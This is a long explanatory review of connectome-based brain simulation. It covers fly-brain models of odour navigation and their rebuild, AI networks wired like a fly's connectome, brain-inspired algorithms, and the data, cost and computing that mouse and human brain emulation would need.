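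Minnick and colleagues say their experiments test "what the connectome supplies to that rule, the valence", and they also ran flies with the valence fixed by hand. With it fixed at 1.44, flies without a mushroom body found all three sources in the small arena, and rewired flies found an average of 2.55. With it fixed at zero, intact flies walked normally but found none. The mushroom body's output was almost identical in every intact run, at about 154 spikes per step, so a constant would have worked nearly as well. These results weaken the abstract's claim that "navigation needs the measured wiring". Without the fixed valence, the rewired flies failed because their valence was too low, and the group had scaled the valence using the intact network.

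### An independent rebuild

Muñoz Arias, an engineer at the University of Groningen, rebuilt the loop from its description in the preprint and ran the missing comparisons. His study, *The cyborg fly* (2026), is also a preprint.

| Condition | Sources found, Minnick and colleagues | Sources found, Muñoz Arias |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 30.25 | 22.8 |
| Rewired | 5.80 | 6.2 |
| No mushroom body | 3.45 | 2.7 |
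| Random walk | 2.20 | 1.9 |
| Intact, odour rule switched off | – | 1.9 |
| Intact, valence fixed at 1 | – | 23.5 |
| Rewired, valence fixed at 1 | – | 22.9 |
| No mushroom body, valence fixed at 1 | – | 24.8 |

The rebuild reproduced the pattern, but its intact fly found 71% of the sources instead of 95%, a larger difference than the margin of 15 percentage points he had set in advance. He had to fill gaps in the description, including the layout of the arenas, which may explain the shortfall.

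The important rows are the ones without a counterpart. With the odour rule switched off, the intact network did no better than a random walk, although it still produced its full valence. With the valence fixed, the intact, rewired and damaged networks did about equally well. He also ran the loop on a male fly's connectome, but scaled the valence separately for each network. There, the rewired flies found more sources than the intact ones, 23.6 against 19.7.

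Finally, Muñoz Arias tried steering the body only through the brain's command neurons, without an odour rule. The body found 5.0 sources with the female connectome and 3.9 with the male, and replaying the same movements with the senses cut off found about as many. So neither connectome has yet guided the body to an odour without a hand-written rule. An AI assistant wrote most of his code, and other groups still need to check the rebuild, but its main finding agrees with the experiments in which the original group fixed the valence.

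### How the model does on the four tests

The model performs far better than chance and nearly as well as a program that is given the food's location. Nobody has tested living flies in the same arenas, so its score can't be compared with theirs.

The results of the wiring test are mixed. The odour experiments cannot pass it, because a rewired network also navigates well once someone supplies the right valence. The pathway experiments are stronger evidence, as is one experiment in the body with every turning rule switched off. As in living flies, stimulating the left DNa01 neuron turned the fly left (by 116 degrees) and stimulating the right one turned it right (by 150 degrees). Rewired networks turned left whichever neuron was stimulated. But stimulating DNa02 did not steer the fly properly, and when the smell receptors were silent, stimulating the left DNa01 turned it the wrong way.

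The type of shuffle matters too. Minnick and colleagues reassigned partners across the whole nervous system. Muñoz Arias also tried a milder shuffle, swapping partners only among cells of the same type, and MN9 still responded to sugar. Feeding in these models therefore seems to depend on which cell types connect, not on the individual partners.

The choice of behaviour also matters. In *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?*, Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared the leg circuits of two connectomes with rewired versions. Many rewired networks produced stronger rhythms than the real ones, but the real wiring was better than every rewired network at making opposing muscles alternate. It scored 0.31 against at most 0.14 in one connectome and 0.17 against at most 0.08 in the other. Guan and colleagues chose the best settings separately for each network, so tuning did not favour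 the real wiring. A similar test of odour navigation would need an interface in which the neurons themselves choose the turn direction.

The model handles novelty better than earlier fly models because nobody tuned it to the arenas and its synapses change as it runs. But its designers wrote the learning rule, supplied the reinforcement from outside, and chose which output neurons count towards approach. When they instead summed the spikes of all output neurons and let reinforcement act on every connection, 19 of 20 trained flies still went to the odour. The synapses had weakened, but the interface no longer turned that change into avoidance.

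In the damage test, lesioning the mushroom body stopped the model from approaching smells, but an untrained fly without a mushroom body would probably still approach an attractive one. Biologists associate the mushroom body mainly with learned responses to smells, and another region, the lateral horn, with innate ones. The model's lateral horn fired as usual after the lesion, but this had no effect on its movement because the steering rule uses only the mushroom body's output.

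The scaled network meets one of the three conditions for copied cognition in a fly, since it learned to avoid a smell paired with punishment. The group did not test the other two, because it did not silence the Kenyon cells after training or try to train a rewired network. Removing the whole mushroom body from a trained fly would prove little, because the valence would fall to zero and the rule would stop turning the fly away regardless of what the network had learned. It is also unclear how far the result extends to other flies, since the learning experiment used one animal's connectome, in which each Kenyon cell has about a fifth as many output synapses as in an earlier brain map.

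## What AI has taken from brain simulation

Minnick and colleagues left their connectome untrained to find out what a fly's wiring does by itself. An AI developer would ask whether a network with a fly's wiring learns a task better than one wired differently, and several groups have tested this since 2025. These groups copy the structure of a brain without needing to know what most of it is for. The older and better-known borrowings from neuroscience came from principles that people had worked out through experiments or theory, without copying any wiring.

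### Training a fly's brain to steer a body

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, used the FlyWire connectome as the controller for the simulated body that Vaxenburg's group had built. Each neuron's state is 32 numbers instead of one voltage. At each step, a neuron adds up its partners' numbers, weighted by synapse count and sign, and a small network shared by all the neurons turns the sum into a new state. This network also receives trainable numbers specific to each neuron, which stand in for properties the connectome doesn't record. The system first learned to imitate an ordinary neural network that could already make the body walk, then improved through reinforcement learning.

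Three other networks went through the same training: a rewired connectome, a fully random network, and an ordinary layered network with more parameters. The network with the fly's wiring steered most accurately at every speed and rate of turning, and its lead over the rewired network was largest in the sharpest turn. The rewired network could also walk, so the fly's exact wiring was not necessary for walking. On a slow, straight path, the rewired network's heading was off by 7.8 degrees on average, compared with 5.0 for the network with the fly's wiring.

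The advantage probably comes from the pattern of which neurons connect, rather than from simulating a fly faithfully. Jin and colleagues treated glutamate as excitatory, an assumption that had spoiled the bitter-taste predictions of Shiu's model. A version without signs or synapse counts still beat the three other networks. The model needs more memory and more time per step than an ordinary network.

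### Sums, sentences and obstacles

In *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*, Cho, Kang and Kim (2026) trained networks on tasks that no fly performs. They took the connectome of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, kept only the list of which neurons connect, and trained one number for each of the 25.6 million connections. One copy of the network learned to add two numbers with a sum of up to 100. Another learned to match patterns of touch and movement on the fly's legs with descriptions written in a 100-word vocabulary, such as pressure on one leg coming before movement on another.

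The real wiring beat rewired networks on both tasks. In the most thorough comparison, which used the language task, the real wiring scored 71.4%, while 20 rewired networks scored between 37% and 58.9%. Guessing would score about 17%. Neither task is useful in itself, and calculators already do addition perfectly, but the comparison is a fair test of the wiring.

Cho and colleagues also looked for structural differences that might explain the result. About 30% of the fly's connections are matched by one running the opposite way between the same two neurons, compared with 0.5% in the rewired networks. Such pairs could help a network hold a signal for a while, but testing this would require controls that keep the pairs and shuffle everything else.

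Mahzarnia and Jamshidi (2026), in *Fly Whiskers Meet LiDAR*, trained a network with fly wiring to steer a simulated robot around 20 obstacles. They fed laser range scanner readings into 37 neurons that sense vibrations of the bristles on a fly's head. The robot reached its goal more often than robots controlled by two standard image-recognition networks and also did better when both cameras failed, but one of the image networks beat it when only the left camera failed. The study's random network doesn't match each fly neuron's number of connections. The group also trained each model only once, so luck may account for some of the differences.

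### Random wiring that does as well or better

Results for vision are less favourable. Correig-Fraga, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2026), in *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system*, passed pictures through a model of the fly's eye into the connectome and trained the strengths of the existing connections. Networks with freely shuffled connections were better at telling circles from stars. The fly's wiring outperformed only the controls that kept the real distribution of distances between connected neurons.

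Correig-Fraga and colleagues conclude that the fly's wiring is efficient for its length, which matters because long axons take more resources to grow and run. Their abstract states that it is more accurate "at matched wiring cost". However, one of the random designs that beat it had the same total length of wiring, because the group had deleted connections until the totals matched. Engineers also have less reason than flies to keep wiring short.

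Dhiman (2026), in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, shows how an unfair comparison can create an advantage. He compared the fly visual network of Lappalainen's group with a random network. When both started from parameters already trained on the connectome, the connectome network had a much lower error after five training steps (0.514 against 0.698). When both started afresh, the gap disappeared. The study is too limited to settle whether the connectome gives an advantage, because training stopped after ten steps at most and the controls kept much of the original wiring. The stricter of the two made 250,000 swaps, each moving two of 1.5 million connections, so at least two-thirds of the wiring stayed in place. Cho and colleagues kept swapping until only 0.6% remained.

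Other groups have used connectomes as reservoirs, training only the readout. In Morra (2022), *Imposing Connectome-Derived Topology on an Echo State Network*, reservoirs with fly wiring predicted a chaotic signal more accurately than standard random ones in some trials, and more consistently in all of them. Yu, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Biological Processing Units*, used the connectome of a fly larva, which has about 3,000 neurons, to classify images and solve chess puzzles. After training on 10,000 games, the larva network solved about 60% of the puzzles, nearly ten times the score of the transformers (the type of network behind most language models) in the comparison. But the trained part that fed the board into the larva's neurons also received a list of the possible moves, marked as captures, defences and so on. The comparison did not include a random reservoir in place of the connectome,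 so it is unclear how much the larva's wiring contributed.

*Determinants of hyperparameter robustness in connectome reservoir computing* (Churchland, de Palma Aristides and colleagues, 2026) tested the 297-neuron wiring of a worm with 96 combinations of settings. The wiring's performance varied relatively little, while altered versions that scored higher tended to be more sensitive to the settings. The method may explain part of this difference, because researchers normally rescale every reservoir before testing it, and the amount of rescaling depends on the wiring.

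| Study | Task | Fly wiring | Random wiring | What the random network keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Heading error in the sharpest turn | 8.3° | 13.6° | Each neuron's connection counts |
| Cho and colleagues | Addition | 92.8% | 67.9% | Each neuron's connection counts |
| Cho and colleagues | Language, average of four set-ups | 61.6% | 44.2% | Each neuron's connection counts |
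| Mahzarnia and Jamshidi | Reaching a goal | 96.6% | 88.8% | Roughly the overall size |
| Correig-Fraga and colleagues | Circles or stars | 64% | 70% | Outgoing connection counts |
| Dhiman | Error in judging motion after five steps | 0.516 | 0.517 | Each neuron's connection counts and most of the wiring |
| Yu and colleagues | Sorting small photographs | 58% | 52% | Number of trained parameters |

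The studies by Jin's and Cho's groups have the best controls, and in both the real wiring clearly performed better. This is good evidence that a fly's connectome contains organisation that helps a trained network, but much weaker evidence of useful AI, because nobody has shown that such a network is the best available tool for a practical task. Good image classifiers, for example, are about 99% accurate on the photographs in the last row.

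### The fly's sense of smell as a search method

The best example of a fly circuit becoming an algorithm didn't need a connectome. In *A neural algorithm for a fundamental computing problem*, Dasgupta, Stevens and Navlakha (2017) noticed that the fly's brain solves a problem that search engines also face. Finding the images most similar to a given one among millions would take too long if a computer compared them in full. Instead, it gives each image a short tag, with similar images getting similar tags, and compares the tags. The standard method, locality-sensitive hashing, multiplies the list of numbers that represents an image by a table of random numbers to produce a shorter list, which is the tag.

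A fly also gives each odour a tag, the small set of Kenyon cells that fire in response to it. The algorithm copies the process in three steps:

1. *Normalise.* About 50 types of input neuron respond to an odour. The brain adjusts their average activity to the same level for every odour, so that a strong smell and a weak one of the same kind look alike.
2. *Expand.* These signals spread to about 2,000 Kenyon cells, each of which adds up around six randomly chosen inputs.
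3. *Select.* An inhibitory neuron silences all but the most active 5% or so of the Kenyon cells. The survivors are the tag.

If $x$ is the normalised input and $M$ a random table of zeros and ones, the tag $z$ is

$$y = Mx, \qquad z_i = \begin{cases} y_i & \text{if } y_i \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose there are four inputs and six Kenyon cells, each of which adds a different pair of inputs, and the two most active cells form the tag. Odour A is (10, 6, 3, 1), odour B is (9, 6, 4, 1) and odour C is (1, 3, 6, 10). For A, the most active cells are the one that adds the first and second inputs (16) and the one that adds the first and third (13). The same two cells are the most active for B, with 15 and 13. For C, they are the cell that adds the third and fourth inputs (16) and the one that adds the second and fourth (13). A and B therefore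 have the same tag, and C's tag has no cells in common with it.

The fly's method lengthens the list of numbers before selecting from it, whereas the standard method shortens the list. On collections of images and word data, Dasgupta and colleagues found that the fly's method identified similar items more accurately for a given tag length. The gain was almost threefold for the shortest tags on handwritten digits. The random step also took about a twentieth as much computation, because each cell adds up only a few inputs. The practical effect has been modest, since large search systems today mostly use other techniques, such as networks of links between neighbouring items.

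Dasgupta and Navlakha's group later adapted the idea to detect whether an item is new. Ryali and colleagues (2020) improved the tags by learning the connections from data, and Liang and colleagues (2021) used a similar circuit to learn representations of words from text.

The algorithm came from experiments on a few cell types and a theory of what they compute. It uses random connections by design, so a control rewired with different random connections would work equally well. The full simulation initially got this computation wrong. Before Minnick and colleagues scaled down the overactive part of the smell pathway, the most active Kenyon cells for two different odours overlapped by 90%.

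A connectome can also supply a design principle directly. In *FlyCNS*, Zhang, Lin and Lu (2026) gave each leg of a simulated four-legged robot its own controller and limited the messages between the legs and a central coordinator. They took only one number from a fly's connectome, the ratio of about 55 to 45 between the complexity of the pathways that run up to the brain and those that run down. The robot used this ratio as a mild preference when dividing its messages between the two directions. With about a fifth of the full traffic, it followed commands almost as well as with unlimited messages, and much better than a version that learned its own division without the ratio. But the ratio is close enough to even that a simple preference for an equal split might have helped as much.

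### Convolutional networks and learning from reward

Bostrom's examples of what AI already shared with the brain included layered perception and reinforcement learning. Both have roots in research on a far smaller scale than Blue Brain. From the late 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of cats. Some cells responded to an edge at one place and angle, and others to the same edge anywhere within a small area. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built a network that alternated layers modelled on these two kinds of cell and used the same detectors across the whole image. Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a network of this type, now called a convolutional network, to read handwritten postcodes in 1989, and these networks came to dominate image recognition after 2012. Training sets their weights, so they don't copy the cat's connections.

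Learning from reward came from psychology. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed that animals learn in proportion to how much an outcome surprises them. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed this idea into temporal-difference learning, in which a program corrects its estimate $V$ of how much future reward to expect by the error

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

Here $s$ is the present situation, $s'$ the next one, $r$ the reward received in between, and $\gamma$ a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. Suppose a program estimates the value of its position as 5, receives no reward, and reaches a position whose value it estimates as 8. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, the error is 0.9 × 8 − 5 = 2.2, so the program raises its estimate for the first position.

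Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program learned this way in the early 1990s, and DeepMind's Atari-playing system used a related method two decades later. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that dopamine neurons in monkeys behave much like $\delta$, firing more when a reward is unexpected and falling silent when an expected one doesn't arrive. The algorithm came before the evidence that brains use something like it, so neuroscience has also borrowed from AI.

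### What came from Spaun's toolkit

Spaun has no known industrial use, but the tools behind it have led to engineering applications. Eliasmith's group developed Nengo, software that turns a description of a computation into a network of spiking neurons. Engineers can run the result on ordinary processors or on neuromorphic chips, including SpiNNaker and Intel's Loihi. The group has used Nengo to recognise spoken keywords on Loihi with less energy than conventional chips use, and to control robot arms that adapt to unexpected loads.

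Its most influential result is probably a method for remembering the recent past. Aaron Voelker and Eliasmith had worked out how a population of neurons could hold a sliding window of its input by storing a few numbers that describe the input's shape over that window. In 2019 they and Ivana Kajić turned this into the Legendre Memory Unit, a component for ordinary neural networks. Albert Gu and colleagues generalised the mathematics in 2020, and that work led to state-space models such as Mamba, which some large language models combine with transformer layers. As with the fly's sense of smell, AI researchers adopted a mathematical principle and none of the simulated anatomy.

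### Whether it is too early to judge

The strongest general AI systems of late 2026 write software and solve research-level mathematics problems, and they were trained on text, code, images and practice tasks, with no brain data. Supporters of connectome-based AI can fairly reply that the first complete map of an adult fly's brain appeared only in October 2024, and that maps including the nerve cord came later. Most of the studies in the table date from 2026. About three decades passed between the cat experiments that inspired convolutional networks and the use of those networks to read postcodes, so a lack of useful products after two years is weak evidence that copying the brain's wiring will never help AI.

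The worm's wiring map has been available since 1986, longer than the larger maps, and its main contribution to AI has come through a hybrid approach. Researchers in Vienna and at MIT built a very small network that keeps a car in its lane. They borrowed its general layout from the worm's circuits, which run from sensory cells through intermediate cells to motor cells, and set the connections by training.

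If connectomes become useful to engineers, it will most likely be because networks based on them need fewer computing resources, since each neuron connects to only a small fraction of the others. Mahzarnia and Jamshidi's robot controller needed about 3.9 million multiplications per step, compared with 11.6 and 18.1 million for the two image-recognition networks. But these counts leave out fetching the connections from memory, which uses more resources than arithmetic in the biggest brain simulations.

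## What simulating larger brains would need

Almost all the wiring that AI researchers have borrowed comes from flies and worms, because nobody has mapped a larger adult brain. Simulating a mouse or human brain would take far more mapping, money and computing power. It would also take information that a wiring diagram does not contain, as the worm *C. elegans* shows most clearly.

### Forty years with the worm's wiring

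John White and colleagues published the connectome of the worm C. elegans in 1986, after about 15 years of work that included tracing neurons by hand on printed photographs. It covered some 300 neurons, 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, and combined sections from five animals. Researchers have since mapped about ten individual worms. An ordinary computer can simulate a network this small, but nobody has yet built a faithful emulation of the animal.

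OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, tried to model the worm from its ion channels up to its moving body. Electrical recordings existed for only a few channels, so the modellers inferred many values from other species. In the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, the neurons drive the muscles but the body sends no signals back to them. The simulated worm can crawl, but unlike a living worm, it cannot follow a chemical trail or learn.

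BAAIWorm, which another group published in 2024, connects a model of the worm's nervous system to a simulated body and environment, so that the worm's movements change what it senses. It has 136 multi-compartment neurons with 14 types of ion channel, and a body with 96 muscles that moves through simulated fluid. The worm zigzags towards a chemical source as real ones do. The group checked five model neurons against electrical recordings and gave the others parameters based on their functional group. An optimisation algorithm then set the properties of the synapses so that the correlations between neurons matched recordings, without strict limits on which synapses were excitatory or inhibitory. The match is therefore partly a result of the fitting. Removing the synapses or gap junctions disrupted the network's activity and impaired forward movement, which shows that the model needs connections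 but not that it needs the worm's particular ones. The model still lacks more than half of the worm's neurons and most of its behaviours.

In 2023 Randi and colleagues used light to activate individual neurons in the heads of living worms and recorded the responses of the rest with calcium imaging, which makes active cells glow. They measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs of neurons, and the spread often differed from predictions based on anatomy. Many of the fast effects depended on dense-core vesicles, the packets in which neurons store neuropeptides. Neuropeptides can drift to cells that have no synapse with the sender, so a connectome does not show where they act.

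As many as 40 to 50% of synaptic connections can also differ between worms of the same age and sex, although the animals behave much alike. A simulation may therefore not need to get every connection right, but nobody knows which ones matter.

Recordings of neural activity might make up for what the map lacks. Simeon and colleagues trained artificial networks without biological detail on recordings from 284 worms, and the networks could predict neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. Based on how quickly errors fell as they added data, they estimated that predicting about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

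Critics of brain emulation often cite the worm as proof that the approach fails, but Schons replies that small animals can be harder to record than large ones. A crawling worm's head swings nearly twice its own diameter every second, and its body twists into shapes that no current software can follow, so the best recordings cover only about half of its neurons. This is a fair defence of emulation, since nobody has yet had a worm's full wiring and full activity together, but it also implies that the wiring alone was not enough. The worm may also be an unusually bad case, because it relies heavily on signals outside its synapses and most of its neurons do not spike. The fly model did much better at predicting feeding from wiring alone.

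### How much of a mouse or a human brain anyone has mapped

The largest dense map of mouse brain tissue covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain. Software traced its roughly 120,000 neurons, but by January 2025 people had corrected the axons of only about 1,700. Projects now under way aim to map 10 cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3% of the brain.

The largest human sample is also about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of a human brain. Surgeons removed the tissue during an epilepsy operation. Software found about 16,000 cells in it, and proofreaders had fully corrected 104 of them when the group released the data.

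Images of a whole mouse brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would take up about one exabyte, or a billion gigabytes. Images of a human brain would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a thousand exabytes). The world's total digital storage in 2025 was about 16 zettabytes. One compression method shrinks such images up to 128-fold while still allowing neurons to be traced, which would reduce the images of a human brain to about 20 exabytes.

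### What a complete map would cost

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the 1986 worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron, and that recent work on larval zebrafish cost about $100. If a mouse neuron also cost $100, the 70 million neurons of a mouse brain would cost

$$70{,}000{,}000 \times \$100 = \$7 \text{ billion}$$

and the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost

$$86{,}000{,}000{,}000 \times \$100 = \$8.6 \text{ trillion}$$

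A mouse neuron costs much more than that because its axon is longer and has more branches than a fly's. Correcting the software's tracing can take a person 40 hours or more, compared with 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron. Schons estimates that proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per rodent neuron, ten times the full price per neuron for a small animal. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of the longer report, projects that the price will fall to about $1 per neuron by 2030.

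| Price per neuron | Basis | Mouse brain | Human brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | Proofreading a rodent neuron today | $70 billion | $86 trillion |
| $100 | Recent maps of small animals | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| $12.50 | Rodent proofreading made 80 times cheaper | $0.9 billion | $1.1 trillion |
| $1 | Projection for 2030 | $70 million | $86 billion |
| $0.01 | Schons's target for a human map | $0.7 million | $0.9 billion |

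The price fell about 165-fold in roughly four decades, halving about every five years. At that pace, the human price would take around 70 years to fall from $100 to one cent. The projection for 2030 assumes a much faster fall, so it depends on new methods.

The third row of the table comes from PATHFINDER, a tracing program that Google Research released in 2025. It learned from thousands of corrected neurons what real ones look like, and it rejects implausible joins between fragments. Its developers report an 84-fold increase in proofreading throughput. If the gain held for a whole mouse brain and reduced cost in proportion, the cost of proofreading would drop from $70 billion to under $1 billion. However, the result comes from a preprint and was measured on high-quality images. Images of a whole brain will include damaged sections and other defects, which cause many of the errors that people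 now have to fix.

Another method makes neurons easier to tell apart. E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, uses viruses to make each neuron produce its own combination of up to 18 proteins, which antibodies then stain in different colours. Software can match fragments of a neuron by colour even across a gap. In mouse hippocampus, this made automatic tracing eight times more accurate than using a single colour.

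Expansion microscopy could make the imaging cheaper. Researchers infuse the tissue with a gel that swells in water, enlarging the tissue until an ordinary light microscope can resolve synapses. One group enlarged mouse cortex about 16-fold and imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours. At that speed, one microscope would need more than 300 years for a mouse brain and about 900,000 years for a human one. Hundreds of microscopes could image a mouse brain, but a human brain would require more microscopes and much faster ones.

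With these advances, Schons thinks a first mouse connectome could cost between $100 million and the low hundreds of millions. A 2023 report for the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated $7 billion to $21 billion for proofreading alone. By simple extrapolation, Schons estimates that the first human connectome would cost about $100 billion.

### Computing power

Computing power is a smaller problem than mapping the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimated the requirements for two kinds of model, one with leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and one with five-compartment neurons and synapses whose strength varies over short periods. Worm and fly models of either kind would fit on one modern graphics processor. A mouse model would need about 100 trillion operations per second and one to two terabytes of memory. A single chip can do that much arithmetic, but holding the model would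 take four to seven of the largest chips, which have 288 gigabytes of memory each.

Simulating a human brain would need a cluster roughly the size of those AI companies use to train their largest models. Schons suggests about 20,000 graphics processors. Data movement would be the bottleneck, as in the largest simulations so far, and the gap between processing speed and data-transfer speed keeps widening. About every two years over the past two decades, peak processing speed has tripled, while memory speed has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of links between chips 1.4-fold.

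These estimates are rough. Schons gives 5 to 10 quadrillion operations per second for a mouse brain, 50 to 100 times the figure in the report he co-wrote. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 figures for a human brain range from $10^{15}$ to $10^{30}$ operations per second, depending on the level of detail, and nobody has settled which level is right. Simulating synapses only when a spike arrives, instead of at every time step, could cut the arithmetic by a few orders of magnitude. But neither kind of model includes long-term changes in synapses, so an emulation limited to this much computation could not form lasting memories.

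### What no map yet supplies

**Neuromodulation.** The worm's genes encode more than 300 neuropeptides, and researchers have identified 461 peptide-receptor pairs. Mouse brains also contain several hundred peptides, but existing sensors can track only a few of them in a living animal. Electron microscopy doesn't show the receptors, but expansion microscopy can label around 20 proteins in one sample, which would help a modeller guess which cells a peptide affects. The modeller would still have to learn what the peptide does to each type of cell and how long the effect lasts.

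A brain simulation needs plasticity rules, which describe how each synapse changes with experience. A connectome doesn't show these changes, because mapping a brain destroys it and so records its synapses at a single moment. Neuroscientists have candidate rules, such as Blue Brain's calcium rule and the rule that a synapse strengthens when the sending cell fires just before the receiving one, but they have tested these mainly in slices of tissue, under artificial patterns of stimulation. Lasting changes take hours to days and involve long chains of chemical reactions that are hard to follow in a living brain. Without plasticity rules, an emulation might still recall what the animal knew when it died, but it couldn't learn anything new.

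**Structure and activity from the same animal.** The same wiring can produce different activity, so modellers need recordings to choose between the possible parameters, ideally from the animal whose brain they mapped. The mouse cortex project has both the wiring and recordings for its cubic millimetre. Researchers at Harvard, Google and the Janelia research campus have gone furthest with a whole brain, recording about 70,000 neurons in one larval zebrafish while it responded to stimuli, then imaging the same brain with an electron microscope. The work has cost more than $10 million since 2019. In 2025 the researchers released a benchmark that tests how well models predict the fish's activity over the next 30 seconds, and Schons expected the finished connectome in 2026.

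Nobody can record the activity of every neuron in a mouse's brain. Microscopes can follow up to a million neurons at once near the brain's surface, measuring each about twice per second. Recording all 70 million neurons 200 times per second would produce 14 billion measurements per second, about 7,000 times as many. Light also scatters too much for microscopes to resolve single cells more than about 1.5 millimetres deep.

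Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose learning how structure relates to function in small animals, where scientists can measure both, and applying the result to larger ones. The best sign that this could work is a 2021 study by Holler and colleagues, which measured synapses electrically in slices of mouse cortex, examined the same synapses under an electron microscope, and found that a synapse's size reliably predicts its strength. A modeller could use size to set each synapse's weight, whereas the fly models give every synapse the same weight. But strength is only one of many properties, and a relationship that holds in a fish may not hold in a mammal.

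### Forecasts

| Source | Fly or larval zebrafish | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schons | 3 to 8 years, about $100 million | 2030s, about $1 billion | Late 2040s, tens of billions of dollars |
| *State of Brain Emulation 2025* | Within the decade, low hundreds of millions | $1 billion or more, no date | $10 billion or more, with an international effort in about a decade or later |
| Eon Systems | Claimed in March 2026 | Reportedly within two years | No date |

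Schons calls his dates optimistic. He says the mouse emulation could easily cost ten times as much and take ten years longer, and the human emulation could come 20 to 50 years late, possibly as late as the 2090s. His budget for the human emulation is less than the $100 billion he gives for the wiring diagram alone at current equipment prices, so he must expect prices to keep falling. He doubts that AI will speed things up much, because the slowest steps involve handling tissue and are limited by chemistry. His dates for the mouse and the human depend on someone first succeeding with a small animal, whereas Markram's ten-year forecast of 2009 had no such condition.

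Eon's reported goal looks unrealistic. The company would need a complete mouse connectome, which does not exist, and Schons thinks making one would take about five years even with the new methods. It would also need a way to set the parameters that recordings can't supply. The catalogue of neuron and synapse behaviour could do this, but Hayworth thinks it is years or even decades away.

Even if Schons's dates are right, the results might be of limited use. He expects the first emulations to combine data from many animals, so they would represent a generic brain without any individual's memories or personality. If the plasticity rules are still missing, the emulations would also not change with experience. And because scanning destroys the brain, a team that discovered too late that it should have labelled another protein would have to start again with another brain.

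Some of the people making these estimates have a stake in them. Shiu, who co-wrote *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, works at Eon, and the report discloses that he holds equity in the company. The report does not seem to promote Eon, since it finds the data for every species inadequate. Still, most of the available forecasts come from people who want more funding for the field, and the report lists projects for donors at every level from $100,000 to $10 billion.

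### A whole brain or one reusable circuit

Most of these requirements apply to a faithful copy, which needs a whole brain's wiring, the chemistry that modulates it, its learning rules, and a body. If the aim is to preserve a person, all of this has to come from that person. The hybrid path may need only one circuit that is useful in many places, much as Lappalainen's group modeled a fly's visual system by repeating one wiring pattern. Cortex looks like a promising source because its six layers and main cell types recur across most of its surface.

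The requirements are then far smaller. The cubic millimetre of mouse cortex contains all six layers and about 120,000 neurons. Proofreading them all at $1,000 each would cost $120 million, or about $1.5 million if the 80-fold saving holds. At 15 to 30 kilobytes per neuron, the simulation would need less than four gigabytes of memory, which a gaming computer has. Training could set the synaptic strengths, and the result would not need to behave like any particular mouse.

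Cutting a block of tissue out of the brain removes many of its inputs, which the Blue Brain group had to replace with noise. An AI developer would have to invent inputs and outputs for the circuit, and a powerful enough trained interface could perform the task without any help from the circuit, as the worm-driven fly body showed.

Developers also don't know which circuit to copy or what it computes, so a piece of cortex, unlike the fly's motion-detecting circuit, has no agreed training task. Its wiring may also mostly reflect what one mouse happened to see. In that case, the valuable part would be cortex's learning rule, and the missing plasticity data would hold back the smaller goal as much as the larger one.

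Finally, the circuit has to perform better than the alternatives. The first test would be to train it and compare it with rewired controls that have the same number of parameters, as Cho's group did with the fly. Doing this with mouse cortex requires a corrected map, and people have so far checked the axons of fewer than 2% of the neurons in the best existing map. A circuit that passed would still have to run efficiently on chips built for dense arithmetic, which handle sparse and irregular connections poorly. It would also have to do something useful better than the networks that AI companies already train.
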